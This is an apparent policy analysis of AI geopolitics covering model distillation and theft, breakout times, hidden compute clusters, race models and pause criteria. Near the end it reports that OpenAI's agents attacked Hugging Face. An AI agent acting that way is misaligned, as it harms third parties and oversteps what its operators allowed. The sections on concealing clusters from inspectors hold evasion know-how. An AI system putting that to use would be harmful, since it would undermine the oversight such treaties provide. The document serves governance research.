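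When *Nature* published its paper on R1 in 2025, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on answers from OpenAI's models, but that the web pages it collected contained many of them.

Distillation is common outside China. According to Engadget, Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs. This counters the charge that distillation is unusual, but Chinese companies are also accused of using false accounts. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither side has measured how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models.

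### What distillation would cost a sanctioned state

If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges returned 1,000 tokens, the company collected about 150 billion tokens. At Anthropic's list price of $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, those tokens would cost about $4 million. Long questions would raise the cost, but it would still be small compared with the $370 million final training run needed to match Grok 4 a year late.

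Anthropic argues that distillation at scale also requires advanced chips. Building a strong student model from scratch does require them, but the copying depends on them much less. Training a model the size of GigaChat 3 Ultra on 150 billion tokens would take about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or less than four hours on 10,000 H100s. A state could also avoid most of the earlier training by starting from an open-weight model.

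Access to the teacher model is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic can require identity checks for accounts that appear to operate from Russia or Iran. It also says that Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable 5's cyber abilities because the safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai then turned to models with weaker safeguards. Tom's Hardware reports that distillation may be helping Russia as well as China, but neither Anthropic's report nor the joint advisory names a Russian, Iranian or North Korean developer. These states can distil Chinese open-weight models without deceiving anyone, though those models would be a few months older.

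### How long a stolen model stays ahead

The advantage of stealing a model depends on how far ahead it is of the models anyone can download. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a model stolen on its release date would give the thief a lead of about four months, minus the time needed to get it running (the table assumes one month). The lead would be longer if the model were stolen before release and shorter if it were stolen afterward.

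| Stolen model | Open-weight lag | Time of theft | Months ahead of free models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 4 months | Release date | 3 |
| General use | 4 months | Two months after release | 1 |
| General use | 4 months | Three months before release | 6 |
| Computer security | 6–7 months | Release date | 5–6 |

To stay ahead continuously by stealing models on their release dates, a state would need about four successful thefts a year. Each would risk exposure and give the laboratories another reason to improve their security. For general use, stealing a model that cost a billion dollars to train would save the state only a few months' wait for a free equivalent.

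A few months could matter much more in computer security. In a joint British and American test in July 2026, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the leading American models completed 28.5. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on the test of browser flaws, up from 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model, so the free alternatives are improving quickly. The flaws a stolen model can find will also become scarcer as defenders use similar models to find and fix them, although organisations are currently slow to make repairs.

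### When theft would be worth more

The four-month estimate assumes that developers keep releasing their best models. If they kept them for the US government and a few chosen companies, as Leicht fears, followers could not distil them. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the public. Withholding models would probably widen the open-weight lag, and a thief might keep its advantage for a year or more, so the weights would be a more valuable target.

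Theft would also be worth more just before AI begins to speed up its own development. A simple example measures progress in months of research at today's frontier pace. Suppose that a stolen model triples research speed for both its owner and the thief, that the thief would otherwise work at half the leader's pace, and that open-weight developers start four months behind and advance at the normal pace.

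| | Position at the theft | Position four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | 0 | 12 |
| Thief | 0 | 6 |
| Open-weight developers | −4 | 0 |

The thief falls six months behind the original developer but moves six months ahead of the free models. Without the acceleration, it would be only two months ahead of them. *AI 2027* describes a similar theft, in which China steals the weights of a model that triples the leader's research speed, but China still remains somewhat behind.

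Rivals already use rented models for some of this work. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to build practice environments and study new model designs, and that SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic does not say how much time this saved. A state that stole a model could use it for the same work without risking a ban, but the assumption that its research would triple in speed is optimistic for a state with few chips. The agents could propose experiments much faster than 10,000 H100s could run them, and Colossus 2 alone has more than a hundred times that capacity.

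## Calculations of breakout time for a state that leaves a joint project

A state that leaves a joint project may take working chips, experienced engineers and a copy of the weights, which is more than a thief could steal. Its breakout time is how long it would then need to reach a capability that the project was meant to control, and the other members would have to stop it within that time.

### The nuclear original

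In arms control, breakout time usually means the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough. Analysts estimate how much enrichment work remains, given any partly enriched uranium the state already has, and divide that by the rate at which its centrifuges can do the work. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran to about 5,000 centrifuges for enrichment and 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. American officials calculated that these limits lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

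AI has no equivalent of the 25 kilograms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, defines breakout time as the time between a group's first attempt to create a superintelligence and its success. It also says that nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce dangerous capabilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the limits on training runs in four proposed agreements: 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's, 10²⁵ in another, and 10²⁷ in the remaining two. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach the lowest limit in about three days and the highest in about nine years.

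Any such threshold would also fall as methods improved. And a state cannot copy uranium, but it can copy weights.

### The calculation

For a state that has to train its own model, breakout time is the sum of four parts:

time to take control of the chips + time to connect them + training time + time for post-training and testing

Training time is the FLOP required divided by the cluster's effective speed. Effective speed is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's top speed and by utilisation, the share of that top speed the chips reach in practice. Post-training is the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

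Suppose the defector wants to do a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about a fifth the size of Grok 4's. At 35 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a cluster of 100,000 would finish the run in 33 days and a cluster of 10,000 would take 334 days. If Abu Dhabi seized the first phase of Stargate UAE, it could finish the run in about 13 days.

The other parts are guesses, because no state has tried this. An experienced team could plausibly take control of the site in one week, reinstall software and test the network in three weeks, and complete post-training and testing in 60 days. Breakout would then take 121 days in total with 100,000 chips and 422 days with 10,000. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

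| Case | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on the defector's soil, training from scratch | 121 days | 422 days |
| Computing needed falls tenfold | 91 days | 121 days |
| Defector keeps weights that already have the capability | 14 days | 14 days |
| Chips abroad, so the defector builds a new site | 215 days, plus the time to get chips | 516 days, plus the time to get chips |

Keeping the weights shortens breakout time the most. If the project's model already has the capability, the defector can skip training and needs perhaps a week to take control and another to load the model. Four eight-chip servers could run a copy of a model the size of Kimi K3, so the defector doesn't need a large cluster. If the model lacks the capability and needs further training with a tenth of the computing used to train it originally, the times are the same as in the second row.

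If the chips are in another member's territory, that member can cut off the departing state's access on the day it leaves. The table then allows 122 days for a new site, which is how long xAI took to fit out the first Colossus. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also puts the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far at about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt site at 12 months. Getting the chips would probably take longer than everything else combined, as the alleged Supermicro scheme ran for more than two years.

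A tenfold fall in the computing needed cuts breakout time by 301 days for the small cluster but only 30 days for the large one, because the other steps take as long as before. The small cluster would then be as dangerous as the large one had been, and many more states could assemble one. A tenfold fall would take about two years at the usual estimate of catch-up progress, a factor of three a year, or ten months at a factor of 16 a year.

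Other technical assumptions matter less for a large cluster. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use a faster, less precise number format and reach half their top speed in it, which makes training nearly three times as fast. With 100,000 chips, this would cut the total from 121 days to 100.

### How a treaty could lengthen breakout time

A joint project would need controls over its members' chips similar to those in MIRI's draft, though the draft would halt frontier development rather than pool it. The draft would bar members from training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for any other run above 10²² FLOP. Existing models could receive no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. Sber's GigaChat 3 Ultra and Abu Dhabi's K2-V2 exceeded the 10²⁴ limit, while India's Sarvam 105B would have needed approval.

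Scher and colleagues based the limit on the methods of August 2025 and set it low partly to leave room for better ones. If the computing needed falls by a factor of three a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in November 2026 could match one that took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025, the size of DeepSeek-R1's run. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient. Without such a ban, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters until they were checking home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 by itself.

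*AI Breakout Time*, an essay on the website LessWrong, proposes that the members agree on a minimum breakout time and set the limit so that, by their estimate, a skilled, well-funded team would need at least that long to get from the permitted capabilities to gravely dangerous ones. This makes more sense than picking a FLOP limit and hoping it is low enough. However, the members would still have to estimate how far away the dangerous capabilities were, and researchers disagree widely about that.

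MIRI's draft agreement would give each member 120 days to move into monitored facilities every group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A state that cheated with 16 H100s would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, on Scher and colleagues' faster assumptions. Kimi K3's compressed weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which is over the memory limit, so a state could not legally run a model of that size on unmonitored chips.

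Inspectors would also track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site. Factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off and let them confirm that it stayed off.

The draft could also slow a state that seized its own monitored chips. Inspectors might allow only slow cables between servers, which are fast enough for running a finished model but too slow for ordinary training. The state would have to replace the cables or use a training method that needs less communication, such as those DeepMind has tested between distant sites. A limit on yearly chip production would keep members from stockpiling large numbers of chips that they could later use for training.

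*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows why a state's stock of chips matters with a mathematical model of a pause in AI development, in which the visible gap between the leader and the follower stays the same but the follower's ability to break out grows as it installs more chips. A state that went from 100,000 H100s to 400,000 would cut its training time for 10²⁶ FLOP from 33 days to eight without releasing a better model. Governments that watched only AI models would think they had as much time to respond as before.

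Scher and colleagues considered a stricter treaty that would dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. They estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for a superintelligence. They rejected this option because the world would lose the use of its existing AI systems, and because they think inspectors can track chips well enough. Under the treaty they chose, a member keeps working chips, and its breakout time may be a few months or less.

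### How the draft treats non-members

Under MIRI's draft agreement, members could not normally sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states outside the agreement. Those states would also need special authorisation to buy other advanced chips, which the draft defines as those made at 28 nanometers or below. That would cover the processors in most new phones and laptops. Members could also stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models over the internet.

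Scher and colleagues intend these rules to make joining attractive, since members could keep and buy chips under supervision. The offer might appeal more to Russia or Iran than to the UAE, because Russia and Iran cannot legally buy American AI chips today and the draft presumes approval for chip sales between members. But membership would not by itself end other sanctions, and both governments would have to admit American inspectors.

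A former member or any other outsider that tried to build a superintelligence would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, members could sabotage its computers or bomb its data centers. A state would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and during that year it would have to send its monitored chips and chipmaking equipment abroad or destroy them under supervision.

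A state leaving to build forbidden AI would be unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger options, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Either would put the defector in nearly the same position as a state whose chips were abroad. However, the chips would need locks that a government with physical access could not break. Scher and colleagues expect reasonably secure versions to take two to five years to develop, and replacing or refitting existing chips would take longer.

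### Finding a hidden cluster

A state might avoid these controls by training on chips it had never declared. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, examined eight proposals for AI agreements and divided enforcement into three problems: preventing the misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips from leaving the monitoring system, and finding existing chips that have been hidden. The proposals concentrate on the first problem.

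Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations need less computing. Inspectors can watch known chips however small the limit is, and in the worst case they can cut power to a whole site. New chips come from so few factories that members could track them or stop production. But smaller hidden sites are harder to find. The next table compares what a cluster looks like from outside with what it could train at 35 per cent utilisation.

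| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Appearance from outside | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant and power lines | 33 days | 8 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 334 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 9 years | 33 days |
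| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 92 years | 334 days |

If training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors can concentrate on clusters of 10,000 chips or more. If it takes only 10²⁴, a shipping container holds enough chips to train one within a year. A low limit on training compute gives more protection against surprises, but nobody could enforce it with satellites.

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts. A cluster of 10,000 chips fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings of that size have cooling towers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, compared with 3 per cent of smaller buildings.

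The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test of software that looks for data centers in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. The true limit could therefore be well below 10 megawatts, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. More efficient chips, however, would let a state get more computing power from the same amount of electricity. At the rate in Leicht's plan, 10 megawatts would run Blackwell chips equivalent to nearly 14,000 H100s.

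Sales records help account for chips that satellites miss. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, still enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's survey of large data centers had located only 15 per cent of the chips.

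These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be hard to hide. A state could generate its own electricity to keep the site out of the grid's records. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough power for 100,000 H100s.

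*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that even the sea floor could hold a cluster of that size, but only under demanding conditions. Such a site would be hard to find once finished, since its heat would be detectable only in shallow or calm water, but building and repairing it would be more conspicuous. An underground site would be much easier to maintain, and its builders could pass off the excavation as mining. Russia's interest in underground data centers after the drone strikes shows that a state can also have an innocent reason to build one.

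Tracking researchers might reveal work that satellites cannot detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier development. Intelligence agencies could notice if a few dozen of these people changed jobs or vanished from public view. Tracking would work less well against a state that had trained its own staff inside a joint project and could explain their absence as ordinary government work.

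### Time to detect, decide and respond

The other members are safe only if the breakout time is longer than the time they need to detect the defection, agree on a response and carry it out. If a state seized a monitored data center, the inspectors would know within hours, leaving the rest of the 121 days for a response. If the state also had the weights of a model with the capability, the other members would have two weeks.

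If the cluster is hidden, much of that time passes before anyone notices. With 100,000 chips already connected, training and post-training would take 93 days. If an intelligence agency found the site after three months, its government would have three days left. With 10,000 chips, it would have about ten months. A defector could also write its training code and collect data in secret before it seized anything, so breakout time would be shorter when measured from the seizure than from the decision to leave.

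Under MIRI's draft, a member accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the United States and China both approve an inspection, the accused must open the site within 24 hours. A dispute could go from complaint to inspection in about a week. But the United States or China could block an inspection of itself or a friendly state, and neither could force inspectors into a hostile one. The draft lets a member act alone on credible evidence, and both countries would review the action afterward.

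In nuclear disputes, governments have taken much longer to decide on action than to carry it out. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear program only after the test. American and Israeli aircraft took less than two weeks to strike Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025, but the dispute over those sites had lasted more than twenty years. Data centers are easier targets than buried centrifuges, as the drone strikes on Yandex showed. A government would still have to decide to attack another state over a training run, probably based on secret and uncertain evidence.

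The other members could instead resume their own development. In a worked example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, the leader pauses for 36 months while a follower secretly continues and overtakes it. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final capability level in the paper's model first, in month 39.6. The importance of a breakout therefore depends less on whether the defector passes the old frontier than on whether it can use its new capability to do serious harm before the leader catches up.

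A long notice period could make this response harder. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a scenario in which an outsider that was far behind gets enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. The outsider could build a site in four to 12 months. Members that had to wait out MIRI's 12-month notice period before resuming development might start after the outsider had finished. A shorter period would protect them, but it would also help a member that wanted to leave and build a dangerous model. The treaty could let members suspend the limits together when an outsider crosses them, but require a member leaving alone to wait the full year.

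A joint project's most important choice is who can use the weights. If one member can load the model without the others, it can break out in about two weeks, and restrictions on its chips hardly help. The project could encrypt the weights and divide the keys among several members, but someone would still have to guard the unencrypted copy while the model was running. The second most important choice is where the chips are and who can switch them off, because a defector that loses its chips may need years to replace them. The third is the size of each member's cluster. With 10,000 chips instead of 100,000, a state would need ten more months to train from scratch, but this delay shrinks as methods improve.

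No state has tested such a system. Barnett and Scher list as an open research question how long an actor would need to make chips, build a data center or reach a given capability. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze what should happen after inspectors find a violation, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate ways to check compliance, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff. Many of the technical devices do not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the chip-based methods until much more research is done. Whistleblower programs could start soonest, but few people in North Korea could safely use one.

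## Models of how far behind a rival must be to stop driving a race

A joint project that wanted to slow down, for example to test a dangerous model properly, would have to decide which outsiders it could safely ignore. Economists in the 1980s studied a similar question about how far behind a company must be before it gives up on a patent. Later researchers built related models of states and AI laboratories. None of these models gives the required gap in months, but they show what it depends on.

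### When a follower gives up

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, models two firms that want the same patent. Each pays a fixed cost for every month of research, and its monthly chance of success rises with experience. One firm alone would make a profit on average, but two firms that both kept going would lose money.

Under these assumptions, the firm that starts second drops out immediately, even if it is only a day behind. If both firms continued, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to make continuing worthwhile despite the competition. It would never quit after that, so the follower would have to. The follower can foresee this, so it saves its money. It might still have won the patent by luck, but it could never have become more likely to win than the leader.

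A chance to leap ahead can keep a follower in the race. If the research has two stages, a preliminary invention and a finished design, the follower may keep competing because it would become the favourite by making the preliminary invention first. Delays in learning what a rival is doing have a similar effect, because the follower can catch up before the leader responds. In these versions of the model, firms that are nearly level compete hard, and a firm that falls far enough behind quits.

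As a rough example of the two-stage model with invented numbers, suppose that the prize is worth $100 billion and the leader has already finished the first stage. The second stage costs $10 billion a year and takes a competitor two years on average. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, drawing level with the leader is worth about $38 billion. If the first stage also costs $10 billion a year, a follower should continue only if it expects to finish that stage within 3.8 years. If the follower and the leader both value the prize at $200 billion, the limit rises to 8.6 years.

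In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Who wins depends on how much each side values the prize, how patient and efficient it is, and how far it has to go. When Harris and Vickers (1987) added uncertainty in *Racing with Uncertainty*, the leader worked harder than the follower, and effort rose as the gap narrowed.

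These race models assume that the winner takes most of the prize. That may be true of a race to dominate the world with superintelligence, but a state that wants a model to translate documents or find software flaws can benefit from one even if ten other states already have one. Russia and India have kept training models with no prospect of leading, and patent-race theory gives them no reason to stop.

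### How a lead pays for safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, apply similar reasoning to teams that can get ahead by skipping safety precautions. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

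Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once Δ is at least *s* × *e*, so the leader can choose:

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

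With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60 per cent risk of disaster. A lead of 0.5 would let it take every precaution. At an enmity of 1, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, it would need a lead of 1, which is the most any team can gain by dropping all its precautions. The lead a team needs to ignore a rival is therefore the enmity multiplied by the most the rival could gain by dropping its precautions.

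The next table gives the overall risk of disaster if capabilities range from 0 to 1 and everyone knows them.

| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 42% | 67% |
| Five teams | 67% | 83% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the model draws every team's capability from the same range, so with more teams, the second is usually closer to the first. Only the gap between the top two affects the leader's choice, so a distant third, such as a middle power with a hundredth of the leaders' computing power, changes nothing. On this model, the United States and China would determine each other's level of caution, and Iran would have no effect on either.

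The race in the model also happens in a single moment, so nobody can catch up while the leader takes precautions. That makes the model a poor guide to a long pause, during which a distant outsider would keep working.

### When a wider gap is more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a new technology. The most powerful version it can build carries the highest risk of disaster, and a weaker version that it understands better is safer. A state that reaches the highest of three knowledge levels can deploy without any risk. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces a state's payoff by *e*, which is always less than 1.

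A simplified case shows why a laggard might gamble. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits, and that losing costs it *e*, on a scale where a disaster costs 1. If it deploys now, it has a 40 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 per cent chance of losing anyway. The expected cost of deploying is 0.1 + 0.5*e*, so deploying is better whenever *e* is above 0.2. If its chance of winning is only 1 per cent and the risk of disaster is unchanged, *e* has to be above about 0.91.

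A hostile laggard with a real chance of winning is willing to cut corners on safety. The danger falls if it catches up, because it can then build an equally powerful system more safely. The leader may also hurry, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard is less hostile, or too far behind to win even by cutting corners, it waits, and a gap is then safer than a tie. The risk is often lowest when the laggard is hopelessly far behind, and it rises as the laggard starts to catch up.

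Most middle powers lack either the capability or the motive to gamble on a race. Russia and Iran may be hostile enough to gamble but do not have the capability, while France and South Korea are more capable but have much less reason to fear an American victory. A state that left a joint project and took trained staff or a copy of the weights could have both, and would be a more dangerous rival than an outsider with the same number of chips.

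Sharing safety methods with such a state could backfire. In one of the model's numerical examples, with enmity at 0.3, the laggard deploys only if doing so carries a disaster risk below about 17 per cent. A small improvement in safety could therefore lead it to deploy. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a different bargain, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for leading are high, this works only if the gap between them is in a middle range.

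These results assume that both states learn at the same average rate and settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour that neither wants to abandon. Real governments might behave more dangerously. Stafford and colleagues also tested versions with more players and without a risk-free knowledge level, and got broadly similar results.

### Whether middle powers can compete or deter

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* makes a qualitative argument about superpowers. It assumes that no international agreement prevents dangerous development and that AI systems come to do most AI research. The country with the best AI would then improve its AI fastest, so its lead would grow until it could overpower everyone else. The race would end in one superpower's dominance, loss of control over the AI, or a war started by a superpower that could see it was losing.

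Middle powers could neither compete in this race nor stop it alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay it by withholding supplies, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but it would be hard to define exactly which AI research would trigger an attack, and the threat has no smaller steps that a government could try first. The remaining option, which the paper calls a "Vassal's Wager", is to side with one superpower and hope that it wins, keeps control of its AI and respects its ally's independence.

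If this is right, the size of an outsider's current lag hardly matters, because the lag will grow anyway. But the claim that it will grow is the weakest part of the argument. So far, the best open-weight models have stayed about four months behind the best closed ones, even though leading laboratories now use AI for much of their programming. Followers can keep copying and distilling as long as the leaders sell access to their best models, and automated researchers still need chips for their experiments. The paper itself says that its forecasts become much less certain if progress levels off before AI can automate AI research.

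According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), some actors will treat AI as a winner-take-all contest, while others will see an ordinary technology race with economic and military stakes but no final winner. A government that sees an ordinary race would have little reason to start a preventive war. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the belief that the first to reach superintelligence could take over the world may be enough to start an arms race, even if it is false.

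The research organisation Forethought argues that middle powers allied with the United States have leverage because Washington needs their chips, machines and diplomatic support to beat China. They can demand access to frontier AI in return, but they would have to be willing to supply China instead, which Forethought admits is far outside current politics. Later they might demand a way to disable American data centers if Washington broke the bargain. An ally that tried this alone would be exposed to American retaliation.

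A follow-up proposal, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial*, accepts that no middle power can deter a superpower alone and proposes a coalition. Members would restrict trade with states that continued dangerous research and jointly impose harsher penalties as the research advanced. The agreement would take effect once members accounted for 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. On recent figures, the European Union and India together would just meet both conditions. But a superpower that expected to win soon might accept even total economic isolation, so the coalition would have to act early.

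Fewer people dispute the claim that middle powers cannot compete. Forethought advises them not to develop frontier AI. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, think middle powers should compete in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* doubts that they can build their own supply of chips, data centers and models if costs stay this high. Reed (2026) reports that even Leicht, who thinks allied democracies could afford a joint program, told an interviewer in June that it probably won't happen.

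### An illustrative test for a pause

A simple test combines the lag with the outsider's speed. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions. A project can pause for *D* months if:

outsider's lag > *r* × *D* + safety margin

Here *r* is the outsider's speed during the pause, relative to the frontier's pace before it. An outsider with an *r* of 0.5 makes six months of progress in a 12-month pause. For the project to end the pause at least six months ahead, the outsider must start more than 12 months behind.

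| Outsider's speed (*r*) | Lag needed for a 12-month pause | Longest pause if the lag is 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9 months | 24 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 18 months | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 24 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 42 months | 2 months |

A project without China would fail this test immediately, because Chinese open-weight models are only about four months behind and the margin alone is six months. India's best model was at least seven months behind. A seven-month lag would let a project pause for two months at an *r* of 0.5, but India's true lag is probably much longer.

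Nobody has measured *r* for an outsider during a pause, and a single value would hide the difference between outsiders close to the frontier and those far behind. A fast follower that keeps a steady distance has an *r* of 1 while the leaders are moving. Once they stop, it should slow down, because it has no new models to distil and fewer new methods to copy. An outsider that is far behind can still copy everything the leaders have already published, and might advance faster than the leaders did before the pause until it gets close to them.

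Automated research could change how fast each side progresses. Suppose the leaders triple their research speed for a year before they pause, while the outsider continues at half the old pace. In that year the leaders make as much progress as they would have made in 36 months at the old pace, and the outsider makes six months' worth. A 12-month lag grows to 42 months, enough for a six-year pause. The leaders therefore have a reason to automate before pausing, even though their systems would be more dangerous by then.

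The outsider might get similar tools by downloading or stealing a model. If these tools tripled its speed from 0.5 to 1.5, the leaders could pause for a year only if the outsider started 24 months behind, instead of 12. An outsider that started 12 months behind would finish the year six months ahead. The leaders would then catch up in four months if they restarted at three times their old pace, but would fall further behind if they restarted at their old pace. An outsider with few chips would probably gain much less from such tools than a leading laboratory.

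The test also assumes that the project only needs to stay ahead, but some capabilities would be dangerous in an outsider's hands however far ahead the project was. If the frontier reaches such a capability just as the pause begins, an outsider five years behind reaches it ten years later at an *r* of 0.5.

Falling computing needs also mean that a large lead does not make an outsider permanently harmless. An outsider with a thousandth of the computing that a dangerous capability requires today would have enough in 6.3 years if the requirement fell by a factor of three a year, or in two and a half years at a factor of 16. A pause might slow this down, since the leaders do much of the research that reduces the computing training needs. If the factor fell from three to 1.7, the outsider would need about 13 years. By then its cluster might be too small for satellites to find. A large lead does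 give the project time to prepare defences or restrict chips.

### What developers and governments said in 2026

Anthropic adopted a rule similar to the lag test in February 2026, though the rule does not specify how large the lead must be. The company had previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Several competitors are within a few months of Anthropic, so it would rarely have a large enough lead to require a pause.

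OpenAI has slowed down without waiting for a large lead. In August it said it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A rival moving at the frontier's usual pace would catch up by two weeks in that time. The pause is evidence that a laboratory will give up a little of its lead when its own systems alarm it, but it is weak evidence about whether a laboratory would stop for a year.

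In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination across the industry and between countries to control the pace of progress. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing, according to ANI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. The competitors close enough to affect these decisions are American and Chinese companies, and no middle power has a developer that close.

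A government applying a lag test would also have trouble measuring the lag. Barnett and Scher list how to measure America's lead in AI as an open research question. Published test scores help, but a laboratory may have a better model it has not released.

### Misjudged rivals

During the Second World War, the United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would get one first. But German officials had decided by mid-1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, and German scientists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg that revealed how little Germany had achieved.

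The discovery did not stop the Manhattan Project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The United States was still fighting Japan, so fear of a German bomb was no longer the only reason to continue. The project also went ahead despite concern that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which Edward Teller had raised in 1942. His calculations were wrong, but Stafford and colleagues note that some worry remained until the test.

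The missile gap of the late 1950s was a similar mistake. In early 1960 American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the claim that America was falling behind. Satellite photographs helped correct the error, and in September 1961 a new estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The true number was probably lower still. The United States nevertheless went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

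Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, describes how overestimating a rival can lead a state to invest too much in capability and too little in safety. He adds that a state which learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. In the two American cases, the leader learned that its rival was far behind but kept building, because by then it had other reasons to want the weapons.

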